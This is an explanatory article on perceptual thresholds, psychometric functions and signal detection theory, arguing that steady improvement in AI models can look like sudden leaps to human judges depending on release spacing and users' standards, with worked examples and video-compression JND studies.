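# Human perceptual thresholds and apparent jumps in AI capability

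## What is a perceptual threshold, and what does it have to do with AI progress?

A perceptual threshold is the size that a stimulus, or a difference between two stimuli, must reach before a person responds to it at a chosen rate, often three times out of four. The term belongs to psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates measurable properties, such as weight or brightness, to what people report about them. In early experiments, volunteers lifted two weights and said which was heavier.

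Perceptual thresholds may explain why people who use successive versions of a language model (a program that writes text in reply to a request) often report no change over several versions, then a leap, then no change again, even though the versions may have improved by equal steps. Underlying quality here means how good a model's outputs are on a continuous scale, before any judge or scoring rule turns them into a verdict. The threshold hypothesis is that underlying quality rises steadily, and people report a leap when it passes through the narrow range in which their judgments change fastest. The rival hypothesis is that the model changed abruptly and people noticed correctly. Where the threshold hypothesis holds, the reported leap is a perceptual artifact, meaning that it disappears when somebody measures the same outputs without applying a human judge's threshold.

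Chess is an early case in which public impressions of AI progress differed from measurements. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the win drew wide press coverage, and many people took it as a milestone for machine intelligence in general. But *Historic trends in chess AI*, a case study by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of technology, finds no jump equal to even ten years of earlier progress in the ratings of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The comparison is loose because those ratings cover programs on standard hardware, which Deep Blue did not use, and because winning a chess match doesn't depend on what spectators can perceive. Still, steady improvement can produce a sudden event when it crosses a fixed threshold.

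### Weber's law

Give a person a 100-gram weight in one hand and something slightly heavier in the other. At 101 grams they will do little better than guess which is heavier; at 120 grams they will almost never err. Somewhere between lies the just noticeable difference, or JND, the difference that a judge detects at the chosen threshold rate. In the 1830s Ernst Heinrich Weber found that the JND for weights grows in proportion to the weight a person starts from:

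ΔI / I = k

Here I is the intensity of the reference stimulus, ΔI is the JND, and k is a constant called the Weber fraction. For small lifted weights, k is about 0.04, according to *October 22, 1850*, a teaching page on psychophysics from Appalachian State University. A person can therefore just tell 104 grams from 100, and 1,040 from 1,000, but won't notice four grams added to a kilogram.

Weber's law holds only roughly, and over a middle range. Penconek (2025), in *Weber’s Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition*, reviews experiments in which people needed proportionally larger differences in dim light than in bright light. Hearing departs from the law less. In a formula fitted to one experiment on pure tones, ΔI/I falls from about 0.43 to 0.12 as the sound level rises from 5 to 80 decibels, a roughly thirty-million-fold increase in intensity. Weight does not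 have a single k either. According to *The origins of money*, an archaeological study of what weight differences Bronze Age traders could feel by hand, the fraction depends on the testing method, how the experimenter calculates the threshold, and the range of weights. People also detect smaller differences when they can jiggle the objects.

If people's perception of the quality of a model's answers followed Weber's law, equal improvements would become steadily harder to notice as models got better. This would explain why some people say a new model is no better than the last, but not why capability sometimes appears to jump. To explain apparent jumps, one has to look at how judgments change around the threshold.

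### The psychometric function

Nothing special happens at 104 grams. As the difference grows, the share of right answers climbs along a curve, the psychometric function, which gives the probability of a judge's response for each size of stimulus or difference. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, use this general form:

Ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x)

In the lifting example, x is the extra weight in grams. F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Its location sets where along the x-axis it rises, and its slope sets how steeply. The guess rate γ is the share of answers that a judge who perceives nothing would get right. In a forced choice, the judge must pick one of two or more items and cannot answer "no difference", so γ is one divided by the number of items, or 0.5 for two weights. The lapse rate λ is the share of answers that are still wrong however large the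 difference is, because people blink or lose concentration.

Take an invented lifter with γ = 0.5, λ = 0.02 and F(x) = 1 − 2^(−(x/4)²), which reaches one half at 4 grams.

| Extra weight (g) | F(x) | Right answers (%) | Gain over the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 50.0 | – |
| 2 | 0.16 | 57.6 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 74.0 | 16.4 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 87.9 | 13.9 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 95.0 | 7.1 |
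| 10 | 0.99 | 97.4 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 97.9 | 0.5 |

Each row adds 2 grams, but accuracy rises 16 points between 2 and 4 grams and half a point between 10 and 12. The perceptual hypothesis depends on this unevenness. The curve is smooth, though, and a gain spread over three or four steps is much more gradual than the leap people describe.

Careless handling of the lapse rate, λ, distorts the estimated slope, which is the quantity at issue here. Wichmann and Hill fitted a curve to six blocks of about 50 forced choices in which the observer made no mistakes at the strongest stimulus. They then supposed that the observer blinked on the last trial and guessed wrong. With λ fixed at zero, that single error cut the estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560. With λ free to vary between 0 and 0.06, the estimate was 1.062, almost unchanged. An analyst who ignores lapses can therefore conclude that people's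 judgments change far more gradually with stimulus strength than they do.

Judgments shift gradually with the evidence, even though a sharp cutoff would serve better, and the usual explanation is noise. Nash, Cole and Bigler (2016), in *A review of human sensory dynamics*, trace this noise to imperfect receptors, errors in the brain's internal models and neurons that fire spontaneously. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, derives the same shape from economics by assuming that it takes effort to tell similar cases apart. If p is the probability of choosing one option and p′ is the rate at which p changes with the evidence, Zhang's cost of information grows with (p′)² / (p(1 − p)), so it would be infinite for a perfectly sharp cutoff. When every level of evidence is equally likely beforehand and the payoff of one option rises with the evidence, the best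 response given this cost is an S-shaped curve that steepens as the stakes rise, unless the judge does best to ignore the evidence altogether.

Zhang's derivation does not require the stimulus to be light or sound. One of the examples is a lender who weighs a borrower's chance of repayment, and a reader deciding whether a model's essay is good enough faces a similar decision. The theory would imply that the same series of models could seem to improve suddenly to someone with money at stake in the answers and gradually to a casual user. This is a deduction from a theorem about optimal effort, and Zhang has no data on readers of text.

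The JND is one point on such a curve, and the experimenter chooses which. In a two-way forced choice the usual choice is 75 percent correct, which Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*, describe as halfway between chance and perfect reliability. A judge who noticed the difference on half the trials and guessed on the rest would score 75 percent, though psychologists dispute whether perception really divides into noticing and guessing. The tone experiment in Penconek's review used 71 percent, and *Control of Precision Grip Force in Lifting and Holding of Low-Mass Objects*, which includes a test of weight discrimination, used 85 percent. For the invented lifter, the same curve gives JNDs of 3.6 grams at 71 percent, 4.1 at 75 and 5.5 at 85. A difference below the JND still affects judgments. At 2 extra grams the lifter is right 58 percent of the time, and over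 several hundred trials that advantage over chance becomes plain.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Ordinary users seldom face a forced choice. They read one answer and decide whether it is good enough, which depends on both their standards and their ability to tell answers apart. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. In the theory, each item gives the judge a noisy amount of evidence, and the judge says yes when the evidence exceeds a criterion. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that judges can move this criterion to suit the consequences of right and wrong judgments. Their sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from the two kinds of item being distinguished, measured in standard deviations of the noise.

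Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, apply the theory to people who judge whether sentences are acceptable. A hit is an acceptable sentence that the judge accepts; a false alarm is an unacceptable one that the judge accepts. The two measures are

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.842. A negative c means a judge inclined to say yes, a positive c one inclined to say no. Huang and Ferreira's own toy example is the lenient judge below. The strict judge is an addition, with the errors the other way round.

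| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable items accepted | 20 of 25 (0.80) | 15 of 25 (0.60) |
| Unacceptable items accepted | 10 of 25 (0.40) | 5 of 25 (0.20) |
| z(hits) | 0.842 | 0.253 |
| z(false alarms) | −0.253 | −0.842 |
| d′ | 1.095 | 1.095 |
| c | −0.294 | +0.294 |

Each judge gives the right verdict on 35 of the 50 items, so neither discriminates better. But the lenient judge approves 30 items and the strict judge 20. If they were judging a model's answers instead of sentences, and the underlying quality of those answers rose steadily from version to version, the lenient judge would start approving most answers at an earlier version than the strict judge. The two might well name different versions as the breakthrough. A two-way forced choice largely avoids the problem, because neither answer counts as a yes.

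### How large is a real jump?

Testing the rival hypothesis also requires a measure of abruptness. A discontinuity is a gain much larger than the earlier trend predicts, and AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures it in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred.

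Because the measure of discontinuity subtracts elapsed time, a field that stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress all at once has a discontinuity of zero. Likewise, a model released two years after its predecessor with two years' worth of expected improvement is not a discontinuity, however large the jump seems to its first users.

Real discontinuities happen. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), 12 of 38 technological trends contained at least one discontinuity that was both large and a clear break with the past. Nuclear weapons, for example, equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in the energy released per weight of explosive. The researchers looked for trends likely to contain discontinuities, so 12 in 38 is best read as an upper bound. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around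 the development of AGI* finds no convincing argument that a large discontinuity is more likely in AI than the very low base rate for all technologies suggests, but treats the question as open.

The size of a discontinuity also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. AI Impacts counted eleven moderate discontinuities in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's first-rate warships between 1637 and 1876 when it assumed linear or exponential growth, but none when it assumed hyperbolic growth.

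### The missing scale for text

Weight is measured in grams, and brightness also has units. In *Learning to Observe*, Dolhasz, Harvey and Williams (2019) showed 120 observers pairs of photographs that were identical except that one object in one of them was lighter or darker, and asked which picture was the original. Because they had set the size of each change in units of photographic exposure, they could plot accuracy against it and find a threshold for each of 300 images. Even with a measurable change, they caution that the method extends poorly from simple stimuli to natural pictures, which vary in so many ways that the number of trials becomes unmanageable.

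Some more abstract properties also have a scale, such as correlation, which can be calculated from the data. Reda and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which people picked the scatterplot with the stronger correlation. Near a correlation of 0.4, the two plots' correlations had to differ by about 0.1 before people chose correctly 75 percent of the time.

We can count an essay's words and spelling mistakes, but there is no agreed measure of how good it is. Huang and Ferreira argue that even the acceptability of a single sentence is a percept, like loudness, rather than a property of the sentence. Readers may reject "The horse raced past the barn fell" because they find it hard to parse, even though it is grammatical.

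The lack of a unit for capability matters because the shape of a psychometric function depends on how the items are numbered. If nobody had invented the gram, experimenters might have numbered the weights in the lifting table by how often the lifter got them right. Accuracy plotted against those numbers would be a straight line instead of an S-curve, although neither the weights nor the lifter had changed. Renumbering the items without changing their order can straighten a psychometric function in this way, or make it rise abruptly. The claim that a model improved by equal steps therefore depends on the chosen scale as much as on the model. So does the rival hypothesis, because a sudden gain on one scale may be an ordinary one on another. Sensitivity (d′) avoids this problem because it depends only on how often a judge accepts good and bad items, but somebody must first decide which items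 are good.

Researchers who study text have to use proxies for underlying quality, such as the computing power that went into a model, its score on a test, or its Elo rating, which is calculated from the votes of people who compare its answers with another model's. Quality depends partly on computing power but may not be proportional to it. A test score depends on a scoring rule, which can have its own threshold, and Elo ratings depend on the same human judges whose perception is in question.

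## Can a steady improvement look like a jump to a human judge?

A steady improvement can look like a jump if people meet it in large enough steps and judge each step as good enough or not. The argument rests on four premises:

- Underlying quality rises smoothly.
- A judge's chance of accepting an answer follows an S-shaped curve as quality rises.
- People see only separate releases, not the progress in between.
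- People sum up each release as a yes or a no, such as "it can fix my code" or "it can't".

If progress is smooth and the human response to quality is S-shaped, equal steps in quality bring unequal gains in acceptance. For most of the gain to fall in one release, the releases must also be far apart. Even then, a user who kept a tally of acceptable answers would describe the gain as a rise from one percentage to another. Only a yes-or-no summary would describe it as a useless model becoming useful. Smooth progress doesn't produce the apparent jump, since people would also notice a leap in quality. The assumption matters because without it, the people reporting a jump would be right.

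### Six models at equal steps

A simple formula for acceptance puts numbers on the argument:

P(accept) = Φ((q − r)/σ)

q is the underlying quality of a model's answers, r is the judge's standard, and σ is the judging noise, or how much the judge's impression varies between answers of the same quality. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a proportion. When q equals r, the judge accepts half the answers. This is the yes-or-no task of signal detection theory, with r as the criterion and no lapses.

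Suppose a company releases six models, each better than the last by one σ, and a user's standard lies halfway between the third and the fourth. The last column below adds the yes-or-no summary, in which the user tries nine answers from each model and calls it usable if at least five are acceptable.

| Quality minus standard | Answers accepted (%) | Gain (points) | Chance of the verdict "usable" (%) |
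|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5σ | 0.6 | – | under 0.1 |
| −1.5σ | 6.7 | 6 | under 0.1 |
| −0.5σ | 30.9 | 24 | 11 |
| +0.5σ | 69.1 | 38 | 89 |
| +1.5σ | 93.3 | 24 | over 99.9 |
| +2.5σ | 99.4 | 6 | over 99.9 |

Five equal steps in quality bring gains of 6, 24, 38, 24 and 6 points. The user's overall verdict changes even more unevenly, because taking the majority of nine tries averages out most of their noise. This assumes that the user's errors on the nine answers are independent. The user will probably dismiss the first three models, approve the last three, and remember the fourth as the breakthrough.

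The breakthrough disappears if the user compares neighbouring models' answers side by side and picks the better one. Both answers carry noise, so the chance of picking the better model's answer is Φ(1/√2), or 76 percent. This chance is the same for all five pairs because a forced choice involves no criterion.

The jump therefore comes from the user's standard, not from insensitive perception. Noise in judgment makes the jump more gradual. A judge with no noise would reject every answer from the first three models and accept every answer from the last three, which is the sharpest jump possible.

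The example also measures quality in units of σ, which is how psychologists have long dealt with the lack of a physical scale. In 1860, Gustav Fechner proposed that the errors people make in comparing two weights reveal how far apart the sensations lie, in standard deviations of the noise. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Louis Thurstone saw in 1927 that the same method works for things with no physical measure, such as the appeal of two brands, if one knows what share of people prefer each. The method would work for essays too, but the resulting scale depends on the judge. Any two models one σ apart are equally easy for that judge to tell apart, though the gap in computing power or in hours of work saved may differ from pair to pair.

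### Release spacing

A step of size s brings its largest gain, 2Φ(s/2σ) − 1, when the judge's standard lies at the midpoint of the step.

| Step between releases | Largest gain from one release (points) | Better model picked side by side (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25σ | 10 | 57 |
| 0.5σ | 20 | 64 |
| 1σ | 38 | 76 |
| 2.5σ | 79 | 96 |
| 5σ | 99 | over 99.9 |

If releases are 0.25σ apart, the company needs twenty steps to cover the same range, and none adds more than 10 points. The progress, the judge and the standard are the same as before, but nobody sees the jump that everybody would see if a single release covered all 5σ.

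Whether one gain stands out also depends on luck. If the six models were shifted by half a σ, so that one of them landed exactly on the user's standard, the two largest gains would be 34 points each and the user would see no single breakthrough.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into a single index of capability. The top score rose in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before they answer). Between then and June 2026, thirteen reasoning models set records, each beating the one before by 0.3 to 6 points, with an average gain of 2.2. But someone who used OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023 with a score of 126.2, and then no other model until GPT-5, released in August 2025 with a score of 150.0, would have seen a gain of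 almost 24 points at once.

Converting index points into σ would require an experiment on human judges. A hypothetical user with a standard of 140 points and noise (σ) of 10 points would accept 8 percent of GPT-4's answers and 84 percent of GPT-5's. If the same user had also tried each of the nine models that set a record in between, the largest single increase in acceptance would have been 24 percentage points, with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024.

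Releases used to be further apart. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* points out that 34 months separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, whereas afterwards companies released new models almost as soon as they had trained them. ChatGPT, launched in late 2022, ran on technology already nearly a year old. People who had never used GPT-3 saw about two and a half years of progress at once when they tried it. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, by Epoch AI's count. Since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, and The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the median time in the lead at about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, that is a gain of about 2 points.

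If the spacing of releases drives the impression of a jump, frequent releases should make progress feel slow even when it isn't. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* describes this impression and attributes it to releases so frequent that each step is small. Alex Wilkins, for example, wrote in New Scientist, as quoted by Obsolete, that on many tests GPT-5 had gained less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. Test scores are hard to compare across the three models because, before GPT-5 came out, scores were already near the maximum on most tests where GPT-3 had done respectably. Epoch AI therefore also looked at time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's.

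GPT-5's 25-fold gain was smaller than the earlier 36-fold gain, but it also came after a shorter wait. A 36-fold gain in 34 months is a doubling every 6.6 months, and a 25-fold gain in 29 months is a doubling every 6.2 months. The pace had not slowed, but users of GPT-5 had already seen most of the gain in other models. Inflated expectations could have caused the same disappointment, though, and these figures can't separate the two causes.

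### The smooth-curve objection

A sceptic can reply that none of this is really a jump. The psychometric function is smooth, so it can make a steady change steeper but not discontinuous, and it doesn't steepen it by much. From −2.5σ to +2.5σ, acceptance rises by 20 points per σ on average and by 40 at the steepest point, so the curve at most doubles the average pace. If the company improved a single model a little every day, by one σ a year, the user's acceptance rate would take more than two and a half years to climb from 10 to 90 percent.

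AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity also supports the sceptic. Suppose the six models came out a year apart. Acceptance rose by 6 points in the first year and 24 in the second, which is four years of progress at the earlier rate in one year, or a discontinuity of three years. In the third year it rose by 38 points, against an average of 15 a year until then, which is a discontinuity of about a year and a half. Both are well below the ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity.

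The sceptic is right about the curve, but users see only a few points on it, spaced by the release schedule, and many remember only whether each point met their standard. The apparent jump comes from the gaps between releases and from this yes-or-no verdict. An S-shaped curve is therefore not enough to explain a particular leap by thresholds. The explanation also needs evidence that the releases were far apart for the people who reported the leap.

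The objection also exposes an ambiguity in reports of a jump, which can mean that a product improved a great deal or that AI progress sped up. A user who moves from GPT-4 straight to GPT-5 and says "this is far better than what I had" is correct, since the product did change a great deal overnight, but would be mistaken to add that AI suddenly sped up. Where releases are far apart but evenly spaced in quality, the threshold hypothesis explains why one release stands out from its neighbours, though the improvement in that release is still real.

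### Does perception have a hard threshold?

Perception could still make a steady improvement look like a true break if people could not perceive differences below some size at all. Many psychologists once believed this. *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory* (2010) describes the classical account for touch, in which a person cannot detect any stimulus below the threshold, and all such stimuli feel alike. In this account, the psychometric function slopes only because the threshold varies randomly from trial to trial.

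High-threshold theory, a later version of the threshold idea, holds that an observer either notices the stimulus or learns nothing and guesses. Signal detection theory does not use these two states, because noise alone can produce some evidence without a stimulus. On this account, an observer comparing two weights answers wrongly because the lighter one felt heavier on that trial, not because they guessed.

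Experimenters can test the two theories by asking the same person to be stricter or more lenient. In an example from the Encyclopedia, a person correctly recognises 84 percent of the faces on a list studied earlier and wrongly "recognises" 16 percent of new faces. If this person only notices or guesses, then

hits = p + (1 − p) × false alarms

where p is the share of old faces truly noticed, here 0.81. Signal detection theory instead gives the person a d′ of 2.0, whatever the criterion. The theories agree on the original result but part company once the person changes criterion:

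| Instruction | False alarms (%) | Hits if high-threshold theory is right (%) | Hits if signal detection theory is right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be strict | 2 | 81 | 47 |
| Neutral | 16 | 84 | 84 |
| Be lenient | 50 | 90 | 98 |

High-threshold theory predicts that hits plotted against false alarms will form a straight line, while signal detection theory predicts a bowed curve. According to a text from the US National Academies, experiments produce the bowed curve, which is one reason to reject the high threshold. John Swets questioned the idea of a sensory threshold in a 1961 article in Science, "Is there a sensory threshold?", and his view largely prevailed. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* states that contemporary psychophysics has abandoned the idea. Calculating thresholds by high-threshold theory also gives unstable results in practice. *Signal Detection Theoretic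 Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold* (2024) measured the faintest flash that mice could detect. The thresholds calculated this way depended on how ready each mouse was to respond, while those based on d′ did not.

Signal detection theory has not fully displaced threshold models, which still have many defenders in research on recognition memory, as Sanford and Halberda (2023) acknowledge in *A Shared Intuitive (Mis)understanding of Psychophysical Law*. Signal detection theory also does not rule out every limit. Adding one hydrogen atom to a pound weight presumably makes no nerve cell fire. But any such limit lies at or below the nervous system's own noise, far below the differences that experimenters report as JNDs.

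Sanford and Halberda briefly showed people two groups of dots and asked which had more. With 50 dots against 51, people chose correctly 51.3 percent of the time, reliably above chance, even though textbook accounts put the limit for adults at around 8 against 9. Earlier studies had found chance performance on hard comparisons because they were too small to detect such a slight effect. It takes about 6,000 trials for 51.3 percent to be two standard errors above 50 percent.

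An experiment with dots can't provide a Weber fraction for text, but the form of its result applies to essays if the evidence readers draw from them is noisy and continuous. In that case, a small improvement in a model's writing shifts readers' choices by a small amount, and no improvement is too small to have an effect.

All this concerns choices, but a person who says a model suddenly improved is describing an experience. Sanford and Halberda distinguish a behavioural JND, below which people would choose at chance, from a conscious one, below which they would feel that they were only guessing. The two can differ. In blindsight, for example, patients can identify objects in a part of their visual field where they deny seeing anything. Such cases are consistent with a sharp threshold for awareness even if perception is smooth, but also with awareness that dims gradually. If awareness has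 a threshold, a user could become aware of a smooth improvement all at once, which would weaken the sceptic's objection. Psychologists have not settled whether it does, and the evidence for a threshold comes from studies of briefly shown images and patients with brain damage, not of people who spend an hour with a chatbot.

### Why people expect a cut-off

Most people believe in a hard threshold below which differences are impossible to perceive, whether or not one exists. Sanford and Halberda surveyed 37 psychology undergraduates and 100 online workers. Between 72.5 and 94.4 percent endorsed statements expressing this belief, depending on the question and the group.

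They then asked people to imagine holding two bags, each containing 3,000 grains of sand, while somebody added a single grain to one of them. People had to say whether they would have any sense of which bag was heavier or would be "completely guessing". Every undergraduate chose guessing, and so did more than 96 percent of the online workers, both in this version and in one where somebody removed a grain. Signal detection theory, combined with a published estimate of people's sensitivity to weight, implies that they would be right 50.08 percent of the time.

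In ordinary speech, "completely guessing" is a fair description of 50.08 percent. The advantage over chance is so small that an experimenter would need about a million and a half trials to put it two standard errors above 50 percent. Sanford and Halberda suggest roughly 100,000, which is too few.

The answers about larger differences are more informative. Only 57 percent of the online workers said they could tell 10 pounds from 11 by feel. With the same estimate of sensitivity, people would get that comparison right about 72 percent of the time. On average, the undergraduates said someone would have to add 418 grains to a bag before they could feel the difference, and the online workers said 461, about 15 percent of the bag. These averages were high even though the researchers had dropped 17 people who gave answers above 1,000.

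Such beliefs could distort how people talk about AI. A user who assumes that differences are either perceptible or not will think three successive versions were the same if they noticed no change, then credit the fourth with the whole improvement when they do notice one. If the improvement was steady, all four versions contributed. Sanford and Halberda asked only about weights, dots, sounds and the like, so applying their findings to AI is an extrapolation, but it would be easy to test by asking users the same true-or-false questions about successive chatbots.

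### When judges disagree

The discussion so far has assumed one judge with one standard, but actual users have many standards. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that two models from the end of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, felt like an inflection point. Models that had got "incrementally better" had crossed "an invisible capability line", he wrote, and much harder coding problems opened up. His account describes the same effect as the acceptance formula. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, judged that GPT-5.2, released four weeks after GPT-5.1, was not a step change, and noted a muted reaction from people tired of new models.

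Neither model stands out on Epoch AI's index. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0, level with GPT-5 three months earlier, and GPT-5.2 scored 153.3, slightly below the trend line for that date. This favours a threshold as the explanation in Willison's case, but not decisively, because the index averages over many subjects and could miss a leap confined to coding. The threshold may also lie in the tasks rather than in the observer, since a program that almost works is often useless.

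If people's standards are spread around an average μ with standard deviation τ, the share of answers that the whole group accepts follows from the same formula. A judge accepts an answer when quality plus noise exceeds the judge's own standard. For a random member of the group, the noise and the standard both vary. If both are normally distributed and independent, their variances add:

P(accept) = Φ((q − μ)/√(σ² + τ²))

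The curve has the same shape but is stretched. Here are the six models again, with the average standard still halfway between the third and the fourth:

| Model | Everyone has the same standard (%) | Standards vary by σ (%) | Standards vary by 2σ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 14.4 | 25.1 |
| 3 | 30.9 | 36.2 | 41.2 |
| 4 | 69.1 | 63.8 | 58.8 |
| 5 | 93.3 | 85.6 | 74.9 |
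| 6 | 99.4 | 96.1 | 86.8 |
| Largest gain (points) | 38 | 28 | 18 |

When people's standards vary by 2σ, the five gains are 12, 16, 18, 16 and 12 points, which is close to steady progress. Each person's curve is still as steep as before, but their jumps come at different releases. A survey of the whole group would show gradual improvement, while a forum where people post when a model first meets their needs would contain sincere reports of a leap after every release.

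A steady improvement can look like a leap to a whole population at the same time only if its members have similar standards. People who do similar work, such as programmers who all want a model to finish a task without supervision, are more likely to share standards than chatbot users in general. If a very mixed group reports a leap at the same time, thresholds are a harder explanation to support, and the reports are better evidence that the models changed abruptly.

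### The conditions for an apparent jump

The formula for a group also shows how large a step has to be. For a single release to raise the acceptance rate by 50 points, its quality must exceed the previous release's by at least

s = 1.35 √(σ² + τ²)

That is 1.35σ for one judge or a group with identical standards, and 3σ for a group whose standards vary by 2σ. The step must also be centered on the average standard, because an equal improvement that starts above the standard or ends below it will seem to change little. The standard must stay fixed too, since the acceptance rate won't change if the standard rises as fast as quality does. Finally, people must be judging whether answers are good enough, because side-by-side comparisons would show equal steps as equal.

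For the hypothetical user with a noise (σ) of 10 index points, a step of 1.35σ is 13.5 points, or roughly a year of progress at the recent pace. This user could see a jump if they upgraded once a year, but would almost certainly miss it if they tried every record-setting model. A user with a noise of 2 points would need a step of only 2.7 points, which several single releases have exceeded. Only experiments with human judges can measure σ and show which user is closer to a real person.

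## Has anyone measured steps in perception while quality changed smoothly?

Studies of video and image compression come closest to a clean test, because researchers can lower the quality of a picture in small, known steps and ask people when they notice. A group at the University of Southern California concluded from such experiments that perceived quality stays level for a while and then drops suddenly, but the group's method would have produced that pattern whatever the viewers perceived. If perceived quality does fall this way, steady change would look like a series of jumps.

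### How engineers set the quality of a video

Compression software makes a video file smaller by discarding detail. The widely used H.264 format describes each small block of the picture with a set of numbers and then rounds them. The quantization parameter, or QP, sets how coarse the rounding is. It runs from 0 to 51, and the coarseness doubles every six levels. At a low QP, the copy looks like the original. As the QP rises, the picture first blurs slightly and then breaks up into visible blocks. JPEG, a format for still images, has a similar setting, the quality factor, which runs from 1 (worst) to 100 (best).

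### The staircase claim

*Experimental design and analysis of JND test on coded image/video* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2015) introduced a test in which people view two copies of the same picture or video and say whether the quality is the same. *Statistical Study on Perceived JPEG Image Quality via MCL-JCI Dataset Construction* (Jin, Lin and colleagues, 2015) then applied the test to 50 images, each compressed at 100 levels. It reports 30 viewers per image, though another paper from the same laboratory gives 20.

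A viewer first compares the best copy of an image, the anchor, with the worst. If they look different, a computer shows a copy from halfway between them and keeps narrowing the range until it finds the best copy that the viewer can still tell from the anchor. This copy is the first JND point. It then becomes the new anchor, and the search starts again. Most images had four to seven JND points.

Wang, Katsavounidis and colleagues (2017), in *VideoSet*, did the same for video on a much larger scale. They compressed 220 five-second clips at four resolutions and 51 QP levels, but replaced levels 1 to 7 with the original and levels above 47 with level 47. About 800 students in Shenzhen took part, with more than 30 viewers for each clip. The students watched two versions in a row and said whether they noticed a difference. The researchers used a binary search of about eight comparisons to find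 each of the first three JND points. Across all the clips, these centred on QP 27, 31 and 34. Wang and colleagues describe perceived quality as "a stair function that contains a couple of jump points".

### Why the search always finds steps

Suppose a viewer's impression of a JPEG image worsens by the same amount with each quality level, and the viewer calls two copies different once they are 20 levels apart. The search will return JND points at 80, 60, 40 and 20. A stricter viewer with the same impressions, who reports a difference at 14 levels, will produce seven points, at 86, 72, 58, 44, 30, 16 and 2. Neither viewer perceives steps, but plotting the points as sudden drops with flat lines between them produces a staircase.

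The edges of a real staircase would stay in place if the search began at 95 instead of 100, whereas the first viewer's points would all move down by five. With a real staircase, people could also tell apart the neighbouring copies on either side of an edge, such as 80 and 81. The search rarely shows anyone such a pair, because it compares every copy with the anchor.

Viewers' JND points also differ, so the researchers had to combine them. Hu, Wang and Kuo (2015), in *A GMM-Based Stair Quality Model for Human Perceived JPEG Images*, fitted bell curves to the points from all viewers and replaced each curve with a single drop at its centre. This makes the staircase sharp even where the points are spread out. The number of drops also depends on the statistical method. For one image, an earlier method produced five drops and the bell curves produced seven. The clusters in the points would appear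 even if perception had no steps, because everybody starts from the same copy and many people are about equally strict.

The three JND points in VideoSet don't show one person's successive steps in perception. After each search, the researchers moved the anchor for everyone to the QP at which a quarter of viewers had noticed a difference. The other three quarters therefore started the second search from a clip they had not yet told apart from the original.

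### How the share of satisfied viewers falls

The results for a whole group look nothing like a staircase. Wang and colleagues summarize them with the satisfied user ratio (SUR), the share of viewers who notice no difference between a copy and the anchor. If the viewers' JND points follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

SUR = 1 − Φ((QP − μ)/σ)

Here σ is the spread among viewers, not the noise in one person's judgments. The table applies the formula to the first JND of two VideoSet clips. One shows a man talking at a dinner table (μ = 22.6, σ = 4.5), and the other the view from a car driving through a tunnel (μ = 30.5, σ = 7.5).

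| QP | Dinner: viewers who notice nothing (%) | Tunnel: viewers who notice nothing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 95 | 98 |
| 20 | 72 | 92 |
| 25 | 30 | 77 |
| 30 | 5 | 53 |
| 35 | under 1 | 27 |
| 40 | under 0.1 | 10 |

Flaws are easy to see in the dinner clip, which shows a face against a dark background, while fast motion hides them in the tunnel clip. Yet even for the dinner clip, the share of satisfied viewers falls from 90 to 10 percent over between 11 and 12 levels, compared with 19 for the tunnel clip.

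Between 93 and 98 percent of the clips passed a test for a normal distribution, depending on the resolution and the JND point. With only about 30 viewers per clip, such a test can miss moderate departures from normality, and Zhu, Le Callet and colleagues (2022) call the normality assumption inaccurate in *On the benefit of parameter-driven approaches for the modeling and the prediction*. Another distribution would change the shape of the curve, but the curve would drop suddenly only if most viewers' JND points were at nearly the same level.

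The curve also depends on how readily people report a difference. *A user model for JND-based video quality assessment* (Wang, Katsavounidis and colleagues, 2018) compares typical strict and lenient viewers, whose curves lie eight QP levels apart. The centres of the first and third JND points are only seven levels apart. Some of the gap between viewers may come from eyesight, and a yes-or-no question can't separate how well people see a difference from how readily they report one.

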